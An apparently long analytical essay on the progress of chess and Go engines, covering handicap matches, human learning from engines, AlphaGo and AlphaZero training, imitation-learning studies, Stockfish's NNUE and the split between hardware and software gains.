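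The match also gives a rough check on KataGo's rating lead. Because Black moves first in any game, two stones with almost no compensation are worth about a stone and a half. On the European scale, a stone at low professional level equals about 250 standard Elo points, so the handicap is worth at least 370 points, and more at Shin's level. If the handicap made Shin and KataGo roughly equal, KataGo was several hundred points stronger under those conditions. Games between engines imply a lead of well over a thousand points, which would be possible only at faster speeds or if those games exaggerate the gap.

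### How many stones perfect play could give

Long before computers played Go well, professionals guessed how large a handicap they would need against a perfect player. According to a user in the *Code Name* thread, Go Seigen, perhaps the greatest player of the twentieth century, said that against God he would be unsure of the result with two handicap stones, quite sure of winning with three, and willing to bet his life with four.

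KataGo now seems to be close to that level. Morse believes that a perfect player would be at most one stone stronger, or about 14 points, and probably no more than seven or eight points. If Shin is evenly matched with KataGo when he receives an 18½-point handicap, a perfect player could give him between 26 and 32 points, which is more than two stones and no more than three. This agrees well with Go Seigen's guess.

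Morse's estimate calls for some caution because it relies mainly on games between KataGo and other top engines being close. Two copies of one engine make the same misjudgments, so their games would be close even if a perfect player could easily beat both. A perfect player who also set traps for humans could give them more stones than one who only avoided mistakes.

If he is roughly right, though, Go engines have much less room to improve in stones than in rating points. A fraction of a point can decide a game between near-perfect players, so an engine within one stone of perfect play can still gain hundreds of rating points. That would explain why KataGo keeps gaining on its own rating scale while the handicap it gives the best human stays at about two stones. Measuring in stones would also understate any further progress, much as draws do in chess.

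### The humans improved as well

Handicap results also depend on how well the humans play, and they have been learning from the engines. The evidence for this learning is clearer in Go than in chess.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared over 11.6 million moves from tournament games between 1985 and 2021 with Stockfish's choices. Half the moves came from the 20 highest-rated players of each year, the 20 best juniors and the 20 best players over 65, and the rest from their opponents. The top players improved fairly steadily over the whole period. Juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. The best players made no such jump after AlphaZero, although the researchers had expected one, and their accuracy dipped in 2020 and 2021.

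The share of top players' moves that matched Stockfish's first choice correlated at 0.75 with the rating of the best available engine. This doesn't show that the engines caused the improvement, since any two things that rise for 36 years will correlate. Bilalić and colleagues cite an older, more persuasive comparison, in which West German players in the 1980s, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who mostly couldn't.

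Choi and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Bilalić and colleagues, found that the quality of professional Go players' moves barely changed until a free neural-network engine appeared in 2017. It then improved by about two percentage points in less than two years, with the biggest gains among young players. Another study found that South Korean players doing military service, who had no access to the engine, didn't improve much, while their peers outside the army did, which strongly suggests that the engines caused the improvement.

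In the best-known of these studies, published in PNAS in 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined whether players had simply copied the engines. They found that professionals also began to play more new moves, and that this novelty was associated with better decisions. All these studies use an engine to evaluate moves, so a player who merely imitates engines will look better than he is. With the flying knife, however, Shin Jinseo used memorised engine analysis to win actual points against an engine.

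A constant handicap can hide some of an engine's progress if its human opponents are also getting stronger. Giving Shin two stones in 2026 is a harder test for the engine than giving Lee two stones in 2019. Lee was past his peak, and Morse considers Shin the strongest player in history by a considerable margin. The effect is probably minor in chess, because the best humans improved much more slowly than Leela's odds bots.

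### Losing without a handicap

A program can beat KataGo in an even game by a method that has little to do with playing Go well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. According to Husna and Müller, it won over 99% of its games when KataGo played without search and more than 97% when KataGo searched a little.

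*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes a typical game. The attacker plays poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. Around move 20 the attacker begins to build a small group of stones in one corner that looks dead, meaning that KataGo could capture it at any time. From move 74 the attacker uses those stones in a slow encirclement that takes more than 100 moves. KataGo's stones end up in a large ring around the group, and KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it.

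Ordinary amateurs can beat the attacker because they see the threat, and they can also learn the trick. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo almost every time, so a single rating can't describe their relative strength. KataGo's average strength had grown greatly over several years of self-play, but its worst-case strength hadn't kept up, presumably because it trained against copies of itself, which almost never built the kind of positions the attacker uses to win.

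KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training, and it learned to handle the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers.

Morse said in August 2026 that the obvious versions are "sort of patched" and that someone who tries the ring against KataGo today will fail. He still expects many other weaknesses to exist, most of them too complicated for people to understand and use. Shin won his match without using any of them. When Shin comments on his own games, he sometimes points out what he considers errors in KataGo's recommendations, but Morse describes the remaining errors as mostly small misjudgments, worth a fraction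 of a point each.

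## Training with and without human games

The evidence from training suggests that progress did not slow at about human level, as it should have if engines had been held back by a lack of stronger human players to learn from. Chess engines never learned mainly by copying human moves, so this lack would have had little effect on them. Go engines did start by copying human moves, but DeepMind had begun to replace human games with self-play before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's largest gain came with the next version, which relied much more heavily on self-play.

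### What chess engines took from people

Deep Blue contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. Its evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated arrangements of rooks and pawns. People chose these patterns and set most of their values by hand. Grandmasters, mainly Joel Benjamin, also prepared its opening book of about 4,000 positions.

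Deep Blue came closest to copying human moves in the opening. It had a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games, which gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had often chosen and done well with. If one move's bonus was much larger than the others', the machine could play it without searching. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue took its first nine moves from the opening book and the next eight from the grandmaster games. It chose moves without help from either source only after Kasparov played something new on move 19.

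Most of this knowledge stayed useful after engines surpassed the people who supplied it, since an exposed king is a weakness at any level. Developers could also test ideas without a stronger player to approve them, because a change that wins more games is an improvement whether the engine is rated 2,500 or 3,500. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes the engine's old evaluation as a set of chess concepts that experts wrote by hand, then tested and tuned on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays versions of the engine against each other.

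### How AlphaGo used human games

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, explains that Go programs had to learn from game records, and later from self-play, because hand-written rules worked poorly.

The original AlphaGo trained both with and without human games. In their 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues describe training three networks one after another, each on 50 graphics processors.

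| Network | Training examples | Task | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-trained move network | 30 million positions from 160,000 games by players of 6 to 9 dan on the KGS server | predict the human's move | about 3 weeks |
| Self-play move network | about 1.3 million games against its own earlier versions | win | 1 day |
| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game | predict the winner | 1 week |

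The human-trained network picked the same move as the human in 57% of positions it hadn't seen before. The best earlier program managed 44%.

The self-play network started as a copy of the human-trained one and played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, a small adjustment made the winners' moves more likely and the losers' moves less likely. The final network beat the human-trained one in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% against Pachi.

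To train AlphaGo's value network, its developers needed more games than their human collection contained before they needed better ones. Silver and colleagues first trained it on the KGS games, but it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so 30 million positions from 160,000 games contain much less information than 30 million independent positions would. With 30 million separate games from self-play, the two errors were almost equal, at about 0.23.

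At this stage, human games still contributed more to AlphaGo's strength than self-play. The complete program, running on one machine, was rated 2,890. Replacing the human-trained move network with a simpler pattern-based one lowered the rating by 813 points, while removing the value network, which was trained on self-play games, lowered it by 474. The value network also depended indirectly on human games, because the network that played its training games had started as a copy of the human-trained one.

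The human-trained network also worked better inside AlphaGo's search than the self-play network, although it was weaker on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a variety of promising moves, which gives the search more to examine, while self-play trained the other network to find a single best move.

For the match against Lee Sedol five months later, DeepMind trained a new value network, this time on fast games that the complete AlphaGo, including its search, played against itself. The team repeated this process several times, and Silver and colleagues call it an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero.

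### AlphaGo Zero's loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which estimates the final result and gives a probability for each move. The network starts with random settings, so at first the program plays nonsense. It then improves by repeating a cycle:

- The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and it records what share of them went to each possible move.
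- At the end of each game it records who won.
- Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's shares and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
- If the new network beats the old one in more than 55% of 400 test games, the program uses it for the next round.

For each position, the training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

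Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of it, π is the share of the search that went to a move, and p is the network's probability for that move. The sum runs over all moves. The full formula also has a small term that discourages large network weights.

The examples are better than the network that helped make them because they contain the search's answer rather than the network's first guess. A blunder by Leela, which volunteers trained in the same way, illustrates the difference. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* describes a game from Leela's long series of fast games against the grandmaster Andrew Tang in April 2018. Each side had 15 seconds for the whole game. After less than a tenth of a second, Leela captured with its queen, then lost the queen to a simple bishop check. Its network had given the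 capture a probability of 90% and Tang's reply only 10%. Lichess estimates that a quarter of a second of search would have prevented the mistake.

In training, the search runs long enough to find such replies. Suppose the network gives a bad capture a probability of 0.9 and a safe move 0.05. The search finds the reply, so it uses only 160 of its 1,600 simulations on the capture, a share of 0.1, and the other 1,440 on the safe move, a share of 0.9. With natural logarithms, the second part of the formula is 2.71 for this position, and it would fall to 0.33 if the network matched these shares exactly. After training on many similar positions, the network gives such captures a low probability without any search. The next search can then use more of its simulations on less obvious problems, and its move choices improve again.

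The results of finished games, set by the rules, help correct the network's estimates. If the search overrates a kind of position, the program will lose more of those games than predicted, and training will lower the estimates. This process doesn't require a human who plays better than the program, but it does require exact rules, so that the program can try out any line of play and determine who won.

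When AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run ended, its search was still finding much better moves for the network to learn from. The final network's rating was over 2,000 points lower without search than with it. However, a network that picks a move in a single pass could probably never learn everything that a search finds.

Before AlphaGo Zero, the Go programs NeuroGo and RLGO had also learned from self-play but reached only a weak amateur level. Earlier research had also found that programs trained this way could cycle without improving or forget what they had learned. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, which Silver and colleagues attribute to using search inside the training loop.

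### Human games against self-play

In the same paper, Silver and colleagues compared the two sources of examples by training a second network of the same design on the KGS games. It played better at first, but the self-play version beat it within 24 hours of training on DeepMind's hardware. The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves.

The test somewhat favored self-play. The KGS players were strong amateurs rather than champions. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, so at an even pace it would have had about ten times as many games as the KGS collection by the end of the first day. The self-play network also learned from how much of the search went to each possible move, while each human example recorded only the move that the person chose. But these advantages don't depend on the program being stronger than people, so they would help both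 before and after it reached human level.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison in some ways, because it used the same network design, search and training loop as Zero. The main difference was that Master began its training with human games. It also used hand-written features and, like the older versions, played out fast games to help judge positions. Zero beat Master 89–11, which implies a lead of 363 rating points. A footnote in the AlphaZero paper suggests the two trained for similar lengths of time.

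*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) attributes Zero's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The match against Master shows that human examples weren't necessary for the strongest play, but it doesn't prove that they held Master back, since the hand-written features or the fast playouts could have done so instead.

Better network design mattered more than the choice between human and random starting points. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a residual network, in which information can skip past layers, added over 600 rating points. Merging the separate move and value networks into one added about 600 more. Together these changes added about 1,200 points, over three times Zero's lead over Master. Master's whole gain over AlphaGo Lee was about the same size, though its new training loop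 must have contributed too.

Engines trained without human games rediscovered much of what people know about chess and Go. AlphaGo Zero found common human corner sequences during training, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. AlphaZero found and often played each of the 12 most popular human chess openings, which Silver and colleagues define as those with over 100,000 games in an online database. But engines could learn in a very different order from people. AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders late in training, although Go beginners learn about them early.

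### Learning curves through human level

A network that learned from human games might show whether the lack of better human examples slowed engines down. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero never used human games, so their learning curves instead show whether the games themselves become harder to improve at near human level.

| Program | Point in training | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | 3 hours | captures stones greedily, like a beginner |
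| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | 36 hours | passes AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | 72 hours | beats AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 21 days | passes AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 40 days | beats AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 300,000 of 700,000 steps (4 hours) | passes Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, Go | 165,000 of 700,000 steps (8 hours) | passes AlphaGo Lee |

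*The 21-day figure comes from Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*.*

AlphaGo Zero's daily progress slowed sharply during training. It went from random moves to AlphaGo Lee's level, roughly that of the best humans, in a day and a half. It took until day 21 to gain the next 1,119 Elo points and reach Master's level, an average of 57 points a day. The last 327 points took 19 days, an average of 17 a day.

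But as with KataGo, gains per doubling of training time are more informative than gains per day. AlphaGo Zero gained about 290 points per doubling between AlphaGo Lee's level and Master's, and about 350 per doubling from there to the end of the run. So by this measure, it showed no sign of slowing after it passed human level.

AlphaGo Zero learned faster below human level. GnuGo, an old program of about 5 kyu, had a rating of 431 on nearly the same scale, and a beginner's would be lower. AlphaGo Zero therefore gained at least 3,300 points between hour 3 and hour 36, or over 900 per doubling of training time. At some point the rate fell to about a third of that, but these milestones are too far apart to show whether the slowdown came before, at or after human level. The milestones also come from two different runs, and the larger network in the 40-day run may have needed more than 36 hours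 to reach AlphaGo Lee's level. If so, it gained more than 290 points per doubling between that level and Master's.

AlphaZero's chess results are better evidence that progress doesn't naturally slow at human level. AlphaZero drew level with Stockfish after 300,000 training steps, then gained only about 100 Elo points over the remaining 400,000, judging by its final 64–36 score against Stockfish. Stockfish was already several hundred points above the best humans, at least on engine rating lists, so AlphaZero must have climbed that far past human level before its curve flattened. Frequent draws also make the flattening look more severe than it was.

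In Go, the same method kept improving long after it passed AlphaGo Lee. The finished AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40, a lead of about 70 Elo points, and that version had beaten AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A player less than 600 points ahead would win 100 games in a row less than 5% of the time. So AlphaZero probably gained well over 600 points after passing the best humans, over about the last three quarters of its training.

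### How far imitation alone can go

The leading chess and Go engines didn't depend on copying humans when they reached human level, so their history can't show what would have happened if they had. Experiments with weaker players give some idea. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the written moves of about a billion Lichess games in total. Each network was trained only on games by players rated up to a certain limit, and learned to predict the next character of the record. It was never given the rules, a picture of the board or a reward for winning, and it didn't search.

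A network trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500, as did one trained on games by players rated up to 1,300. A network trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed that rating.

A network that imitates players can outplay all of them because it can take a kind of majority vote. Suppose ten players face the same position, six find the best move, and the other four make four different mistakes. A network that copies them faithfully gives the best move a probability of 0.6. If it picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, it will find the best move 60% of the time, like the group, but if it always plays its most likely move, it will find the best one every time.

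The setting that controls this choice is called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the network picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, a network at temperature 1 can't outscore the best player in its data, because its expected score is the average of all the players' scores. In their experiments, the networks outperformed the players they learned from only at low temperatures. Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a few positions, presumably those where many of the players blundered.

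A vote can only remove mistakes that players don't share, which Zhang and colleagues think is why the last network failed to improve. Random mistakes may largely explain why a 1,000-rated player is weaker than a 1,500-rated player, but they don't fully explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety among stronger players.

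The benefit from imitation fell from over 400 points to about 200 and then to nothing as the players being imitated got stronger. If this pattern continued, a network trained on champions would hardly surpass them. That is a long way to extrapolate from three small networks, since players rated 1,500 are far weaker than champions. But Zhang and colleagues stress that their method only removes errors, and that they found no evidence of new solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

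In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list two ways besides voting for an imitator to outperform its sources. A network can follow whichever source knows most about the question, or it can combine facts that no single source knew together. They tested all three methods on invented facts about fictional people and places, with simulated experts. In the voting test, 100 experts each knew as little as 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, yet the network trained on them answered more than 80% of questions correctly. All three methods still need the sources to know the parts of the answer, so they would not produce a chess idea that nobody has had and that doesn't follow from combining known ones.

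*Mixture of Masters* (2026) combines chess networks that each imitate one grandmaster, with a further component that chooses which one to follow as the game goes on. The combination played better than a single network and better than similar combinations whose parts had learned from random mixtures of games, so the differences between grandmasters helped. But the opponent in these tests was Stockfish at its weakest setting, and the individual imitators scored only 58% to 66% against it. They were far weaker than the grandmasters they imitated, probably because they copied the moves without the calculation behind them.

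An engine that learned only by imitating human games would probably have started improving more slowly around human level or earlier. AlphaGo's developers avoided this by adding search and self-play while their program was still below human level.

### Engines as a source of examples

Chess engines now get most of their training examples from other engines. NNUE, a kind of neural network that Yu Nasu invented for shogi in 2018, made this practical for alpha-beta programs such as Stockfish.

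NNUE gets its speed from the way it represents the board. In the original design, each input stands for a combination of a king's square, another piece, and that piece's square. There are 64 king squares, ten kinds of other piece (counting colour) and 64 squares for each, which makes 40,960 possible inputs. At most 30 are on in any position, because there are at most 30 pieces besides the kings. The first layer stores a list of numbers for every input and adds up the lists for those that are on. When a knight moves, the engine subtracts one list and adds another, and it recalculates the whole sum only when the king moves. The remaining layers are small.

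The first version of Stockfish with NNUE examined only about half as many positions per second as the version with hand-written evaluation, but it was much stronger because it evaluated positions more accurately.

The early networks learned from millions of positions that an engine had already evaluated with a moderately deep search, according to the Stockfish project. This is similar to AlphaGo Zero's method, since the network learns to predict the result of a search without running it. The evaluations presumably came from Stockfish's hand-written formula, so the networks indirectly learned some human knowledge.

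That human contribution has since shrunk. When Stockfish's developers announced version 14 in 2021, they named a collaboration with Leela's developers as part of two major steps forward in designing and training the network. In August 2023 they removed the hand-written evaluation altogether. It was about 250 points weaker by then, according to a page of Stockfish's wiki that a user quotes in the forum thread *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow ie chess interpretation before compression*.

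Stockfish's developers trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which a strong Leela network had rescored. Stockfish's much smaller network learns to predict Leela's score for each position. Leela at first learned entirely from self-play. It had played 7.5 million games against itself by the time of the Tang match, in which Tang scored 4 points out of 44. Human games therefore had little influence on the scores that Stockfish learns from. People still decide what information the network receives, and version 19 gained strength partly from new inputs that describe pairs of pawns.

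Human games could never have supplied a training set as large as Stockfish 19's. The 700,000 grandmaster games used for Deep Blue contain perhaps 56 million positions, assuming 80 per game, and Stockfish 19 was trained on thousands of times as many. Even if the best humans were still stronger than engines, developers would need engines to produce most of their training examples.

Stockfish's developers rescore the positions with Leela because good examples still matter. Stockfish can learn from Leela's evaluations without being limited to Leela's strength, because it searches much faster. People also still help by finding positions that self-play misses, such as the 1713 Go problem and the encirclement attack that KataGo handled poorly.

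Producing training examples now mainly takes computing power. To train AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation chips to play the training games and only 64 second-generation chips to learn from them.

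## Faster machines, deeper search and better programs

Engines get stronger through faster machines, deeper search and better ways of choosing and judging positions. Ratings alone can't separate these causes because all three advanced together for decades. Faster machines seem to account for most of the progress in chess in the 1990s but only about a third from 2013 to 2021, when engines were already far beyond human champions. In Go, the largest measured reduction in training computation came after engines had surpassed people, when KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo in 2019 using about a fiftieth as much.

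### Points for each tenfold increase in power

Thompson and colleagues collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and for Go programs since 1990. They fitted a straight line between rating and the logarithm of computing power. Each tenfold increase in power was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go.

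For chess they measured power in positions examined per second, which grew by 38% a year. On a scale where each tenfold increase counts as 1, that is 0.14 a year, so the growth would be worth

0.14 × 242 = 34 points a year

Chess programs in their data gained 37.6 points a year, which would leave less than 4 points for everything else.

Search depth could explain a figure of this size. Levy and Newborn, whom Grace quotes, estimated that a chess program needed six times the speed to look one level deeper (one more move by either side). In Ken Thompson's experiments with Belle, each extra level added about 200 rating points. At 38% a year, speed grows sixfold every 5.6 years, which would add about 36 points a year. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) uses the Belle result in the same way to explain why ratings rose in a nearly straight line while computers improved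 exponentially.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Belle gained less from each extra level of search once it was rated above 2,000. Levy and Newborn argued that the best programs had still gained 200 rating points per extra level from faster hardware between 1978 and 1989. Grace finds this implausible because it would mean that software barely improved in those eleven years.

The regression has the same problem, since programs and machines improved over the same years. If faster machines had added 17 points a year and better programs another 17, ratings would still have risen by 34 points for each 0.14 increase in the logarithm of power, and the fitted line would still rise by 242 points per tenfold increase in power. The 88% figure doesn't separate the two effects, because the calendar year would probably explain the ratings about as well.

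Thompson and colleagues try to deal with this by comparing changes instead of levels. If power drives ratings, a program that gains more power over its predecessor should also gain more rating points. The Go estimate holds up fairly well under this test, at 209 points per tenfold increase in power. The chess estimate falls to 93, with a standard error of 55, and power then explains only 3% of the variation. At 93 points, faster machines would be worth 13 points a year rather than 34. The chess estimate is probably too low, because programmers may need several years to make full use of a new machine, as Thompson and colleagues note, and because errors in the individual figures push estimates of this kind towards zero. Still, the drop shows how much the original chess result depends on power and ratings both rising over time.

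Positions per second is also an awkward measure of computing power, because on the same machine a more efficient program examines more positions and one that evaluates each position more carefully examines fewer. AlphaZero won its match against Stockfish, although the fitted line gives a rating of about 2,265 for AlphaZero's 80 thousand positions per second and about 2,977 for Stockfish's 70 million.

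Thompson and colleagues base their case for cause and effect mainly on engineering tests, which show that programs do better with more computing power. Few would dispute that, but it is unclear how much of the historical gain came from computing power. A share of 90% is hard to reconcile with CCRL's results on equal hardware, where single-core engines gained just under 50 points a year with no increase in speed.

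### Grace's estimate of one half

Grace concluded in 2013 that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in both games, though she called the chess estimates very noisy. She had direct evidence that software mattered, because on equal hardware Rybka 4.1 was more than 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006.

The Swedish list moved to a faster computer in 2008, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. The new computer had four times as many processors, each twice as fast, and ran a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. Grace used CCRL's results for different versions of Rybka to estimate how much each change contributed. Doubling the number of processors added 30 to 60 points, and the new operating system added about 30. Two doublings and the operating system therefore account for at least 90 of the 120 points, leaving no more than 30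 for the doubled speed. The usual rule on computer chess forums gave a higher figure for speed, 60 points per doubling, and 40 points for doubling the number of processors.

For Go, Grace relied on experiments in which programs played out more random games before each move. In 2008 testers compared MoGo, one of the best programs of the time, with the much weaker FatMan. Both gained roughly 100 points each time the number of random games doubled, though later doublings added less. Pachi's gains also shrank in similar tests, especially on clusters of computers without fast shared memory.

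### New programs on old machines

Swapping programs and machines separates the two causes more cleanly than a regression. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) simulated about 10,000 games in which Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with a hand-written evaluation, played slower versions of itself and a series of older engines. He slowed Stockfish by limiting how many positions it could examine, then used old benchmarks to work out which processors would have run it at that speed. Stockfish stayed at Kasparov's level, 2850, down to the speed of a 100 MHz 486-DX4, a home-computer chip from 1994. This suggests that a desktop PC with the right program might have beaten the world champion three years before Deep Blue did.

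In July 2021 Hippke repeated the experiment in more detail in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He started from a rating of 3302 for Stockfish 8 on one of CCRL's older reference machines, at an average of 22.5 seconds a move. He then played the engine against a copy with half the thinking time, and kept halving until it had about a four-thousandth of the original. This time he estimated that a good PC could have run Stockfish at Kasparov's level from about 1997. Actual PC programs didn't reach that level until around 2006, so the decade of software work after engines surpassed humans had about the same effect as nine years of hardware improvements.

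Some of his benchmarks suggest an earlier date than 1997. Stockfish needed between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move to reach 2850, and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could examine about 140,000 in 22.5 seconds. Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion in the three minutes per move that tournament play allowed. Programs do different amounts of work on each position, but a gap this large must come mostly from better pruning and evaluation.

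The experiment has two weaknesses that partly offset each other. Hippke didn't reduce the memory to what an old PC would have had, so the results overstate how strong Stockfish would have been on one. But games between copies of one program tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so the slowed-down versions were probably stronger than calculated. The comparison with Kasparov also assumes that CCRL ratings and human ratings are comparable.

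### Old programs on new machines

Hippke then tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. His first candidate was Rebel 6, from a family of programs that had been among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s. It lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish. That result can't be used to measure the gap in strength, because a program that never scores could be any distance behind.

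Comparing a closer pair, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021, gave a usable answer. Hippke found that the older version needed about 32 times the computing power to match the newer one. A good home processor ran Stockfish about eight times as fast in 2021 as in 2013, and with eight times the power, the older version gained 189 points.

The two versions were 379 points apart in CCRL's ratings and 631 apart in Stockfish's own tests. Hippke divided the 189 points gained from faster hardware by each figure and concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress. This seems too high, because both gaps come from games on equal machines and so measure only the software gain. The total gain from upgrading both the program and the computer would be the software gain plus the 189 points.

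| Source of the software gap | Software | Hardware | Hardware's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCRL | 379 | 189 | 33% |
| Stockfish's own tests | 631 | 189 | 23% |
| Doublings of computing power | 5 | 3 | 38% |

*The last row counts how often computing power has to double to produce the same gain.*

CCRL's figure of 379 points is probably more accurate than the other rating's 631. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from three doublings, so at the same rate it would gain about 315 from the five it needed to catch up, which is much closer to CCRL's figure. A reasonable estimate is therefore that hardware accounted for about a third of the improvement over these eight years. However, all the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and longer games could give a different split.

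Expressing software improvements as equivalent computing power also avoids the distortion that draws cause when ratings are used to compare periods. The next table adds the Stockfish developers' tests in which version 14 had extra time against version 17.

| Programs | Years | Saving at equal strength | Saving per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PC engines of 2006 to Stockfish 8 | 10 | 100 to 1,000 times | 58% to 100% |
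| Stockfish 3 to 13 | 8 | 32 times | 54% |
| Stockfish 14 to 17, 10-second games | 3 | 6 times | about 75% |
| Stockfish 14 to 17, 60-second games | 3 | 16 times | about 140% |

Software improvement shows no sign of slowing by this measure, even though the rating gains in the last rows were modest. Every row dates from after engines surpassed human champions, so the table can't show whether software improved faster or slower before then.

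### Better everywhere, or better on bigger machines?

A new program can beat an old one because it is simply better, or because its programmers designed it for computers that weren't available when the old one was written. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised this problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) because he wanted to know how quickly software would improve if people put much more work into it. He offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment that could separate the two explanations.

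He proposed two matches. In one, the new engine runs on the old engine's hardware with less and less computing power until the two are level. In the other, the old engine runs on the new engine's hardware with more and more computing power until it catches up. Suppose the new engine needs 1% of the old machine's computing power to draw level, but the old engine needs 10,000 times as much computing power as the new one on the new hardware. Then software has improved a hundredfold on the task the old program was built for, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from adapting to bigger computers. A single comparison on modern hardware would not separate these two effects.

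Hippke's experiments were the main response. They cover only part of the design, but they give a fairly clear answer for the first match. Stockfish 8 would have played at about 2850 on a 1997 PC, when the best program on the Swedish list was rated 2418. The rating scales don't match exactly, but a lead of over 400 points means that modern engines are stronger on old hardware too. Hippke also found that the advantage shrinks on PCs from the 386 era, presumably because no program can do much on a very slow machine.

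The second match reveals little about programs from the 1990s because Stockfish 3 is too recent. The tests of versions 14 and 17 are more helpful, although Stockfish's developers ran them for other purposes. Version 17's advantage grew with the available computing power, as we would expect if newer programs were adapted to bigger machines. The two versions are only three years apart, and the effect could be much larger over two decades.

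Other replies to Christiano questioned whether the contribution of chess software can be separated from that of hardware. One commenter noted that old engines were written for very little memory, while modern ones keep large tables of positions they have already examined. Hippke answered that the size of these tables changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. He also thought opening books were unimportant and estimated that the largest endgame databases add about 50 points. Another commenter said that the NNUE networks in recent versions of Stockfish need more memory than a 1997 computer had.

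Neural networks are a more serious difficulty, because much of the computing happens before the game starts. One reply described KataGo playing at 5-dan level on an online server with a single processor core and one simulation per move. Old Go programs couldn't reach that rank even on large clusters. Training the network took thousands of days of processor time, yet on Christiano's test the improvement looks like a pure gain in software. He wanted to exclude knowledge that programmers could only have produced with large computers, or at least to measure it separately, but nobody has done either for a modern engine.

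Before running the later tests, Hippke had guessed that software accounted for about 70% of progress over 25 years. He compared the 700 points Stockfish had gained in eight years with 375 points from faster machines. The 375 is inconsistent with his assumptions, since 400 times as much computing power at 70 points per doubling would add about 600 points. The estimate of two thirds from the direct test of Stockfish 3 and 13 is close to his guess but better supported.

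### Hardware's share before and after the crossing

Hardware seems to account for a smaller share of engines' improvement since they surpassed human champions, partly because home computers have improved more slowly. In Hippke's benchmarks, Stockfish 8 examined about 1,000 positions per second on a 386 from 1989, 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999 and 71 million on a processor from 2021. Speed therefore grew about 62% a year in the first ten years and 33% a year in the next 22. The oldest benchmarks may be wrong by a factor of a few, but even with an error of that size, growth would still have been faster in the first ten years.

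At 70 points per doubling, faster processors would have added about 49 points a year in the 1990s. Ed Schröder's programs improved by about ten points a year on equal hardware over roughly the same period. Together, these gains nearly equal the 60 points a year that the leaders of the Swedish list gained between 1993 and 1999, which would make hardware's share about four fifths. From 2013 to 2021, by contrast, the tests of Stockfish 3 and 13 imply about 24 points a year from hardware and 47 from software.

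| Period | Points a year from hardware | Points a year from software | Hardware's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990s | about 49 | about 10 | about 80% |
| 2013–2021 | 24 | 47 | 33% |

The first row is weakly supported because it rests on two programs by one author and assumes that 1990s programs gained as much from speed as later ones did. Its close agreement with the Swedish list is probably luck. But the direction of the change seems right, since hardware would still account for most of the gain in the 1990s even if the software figure were doubled.

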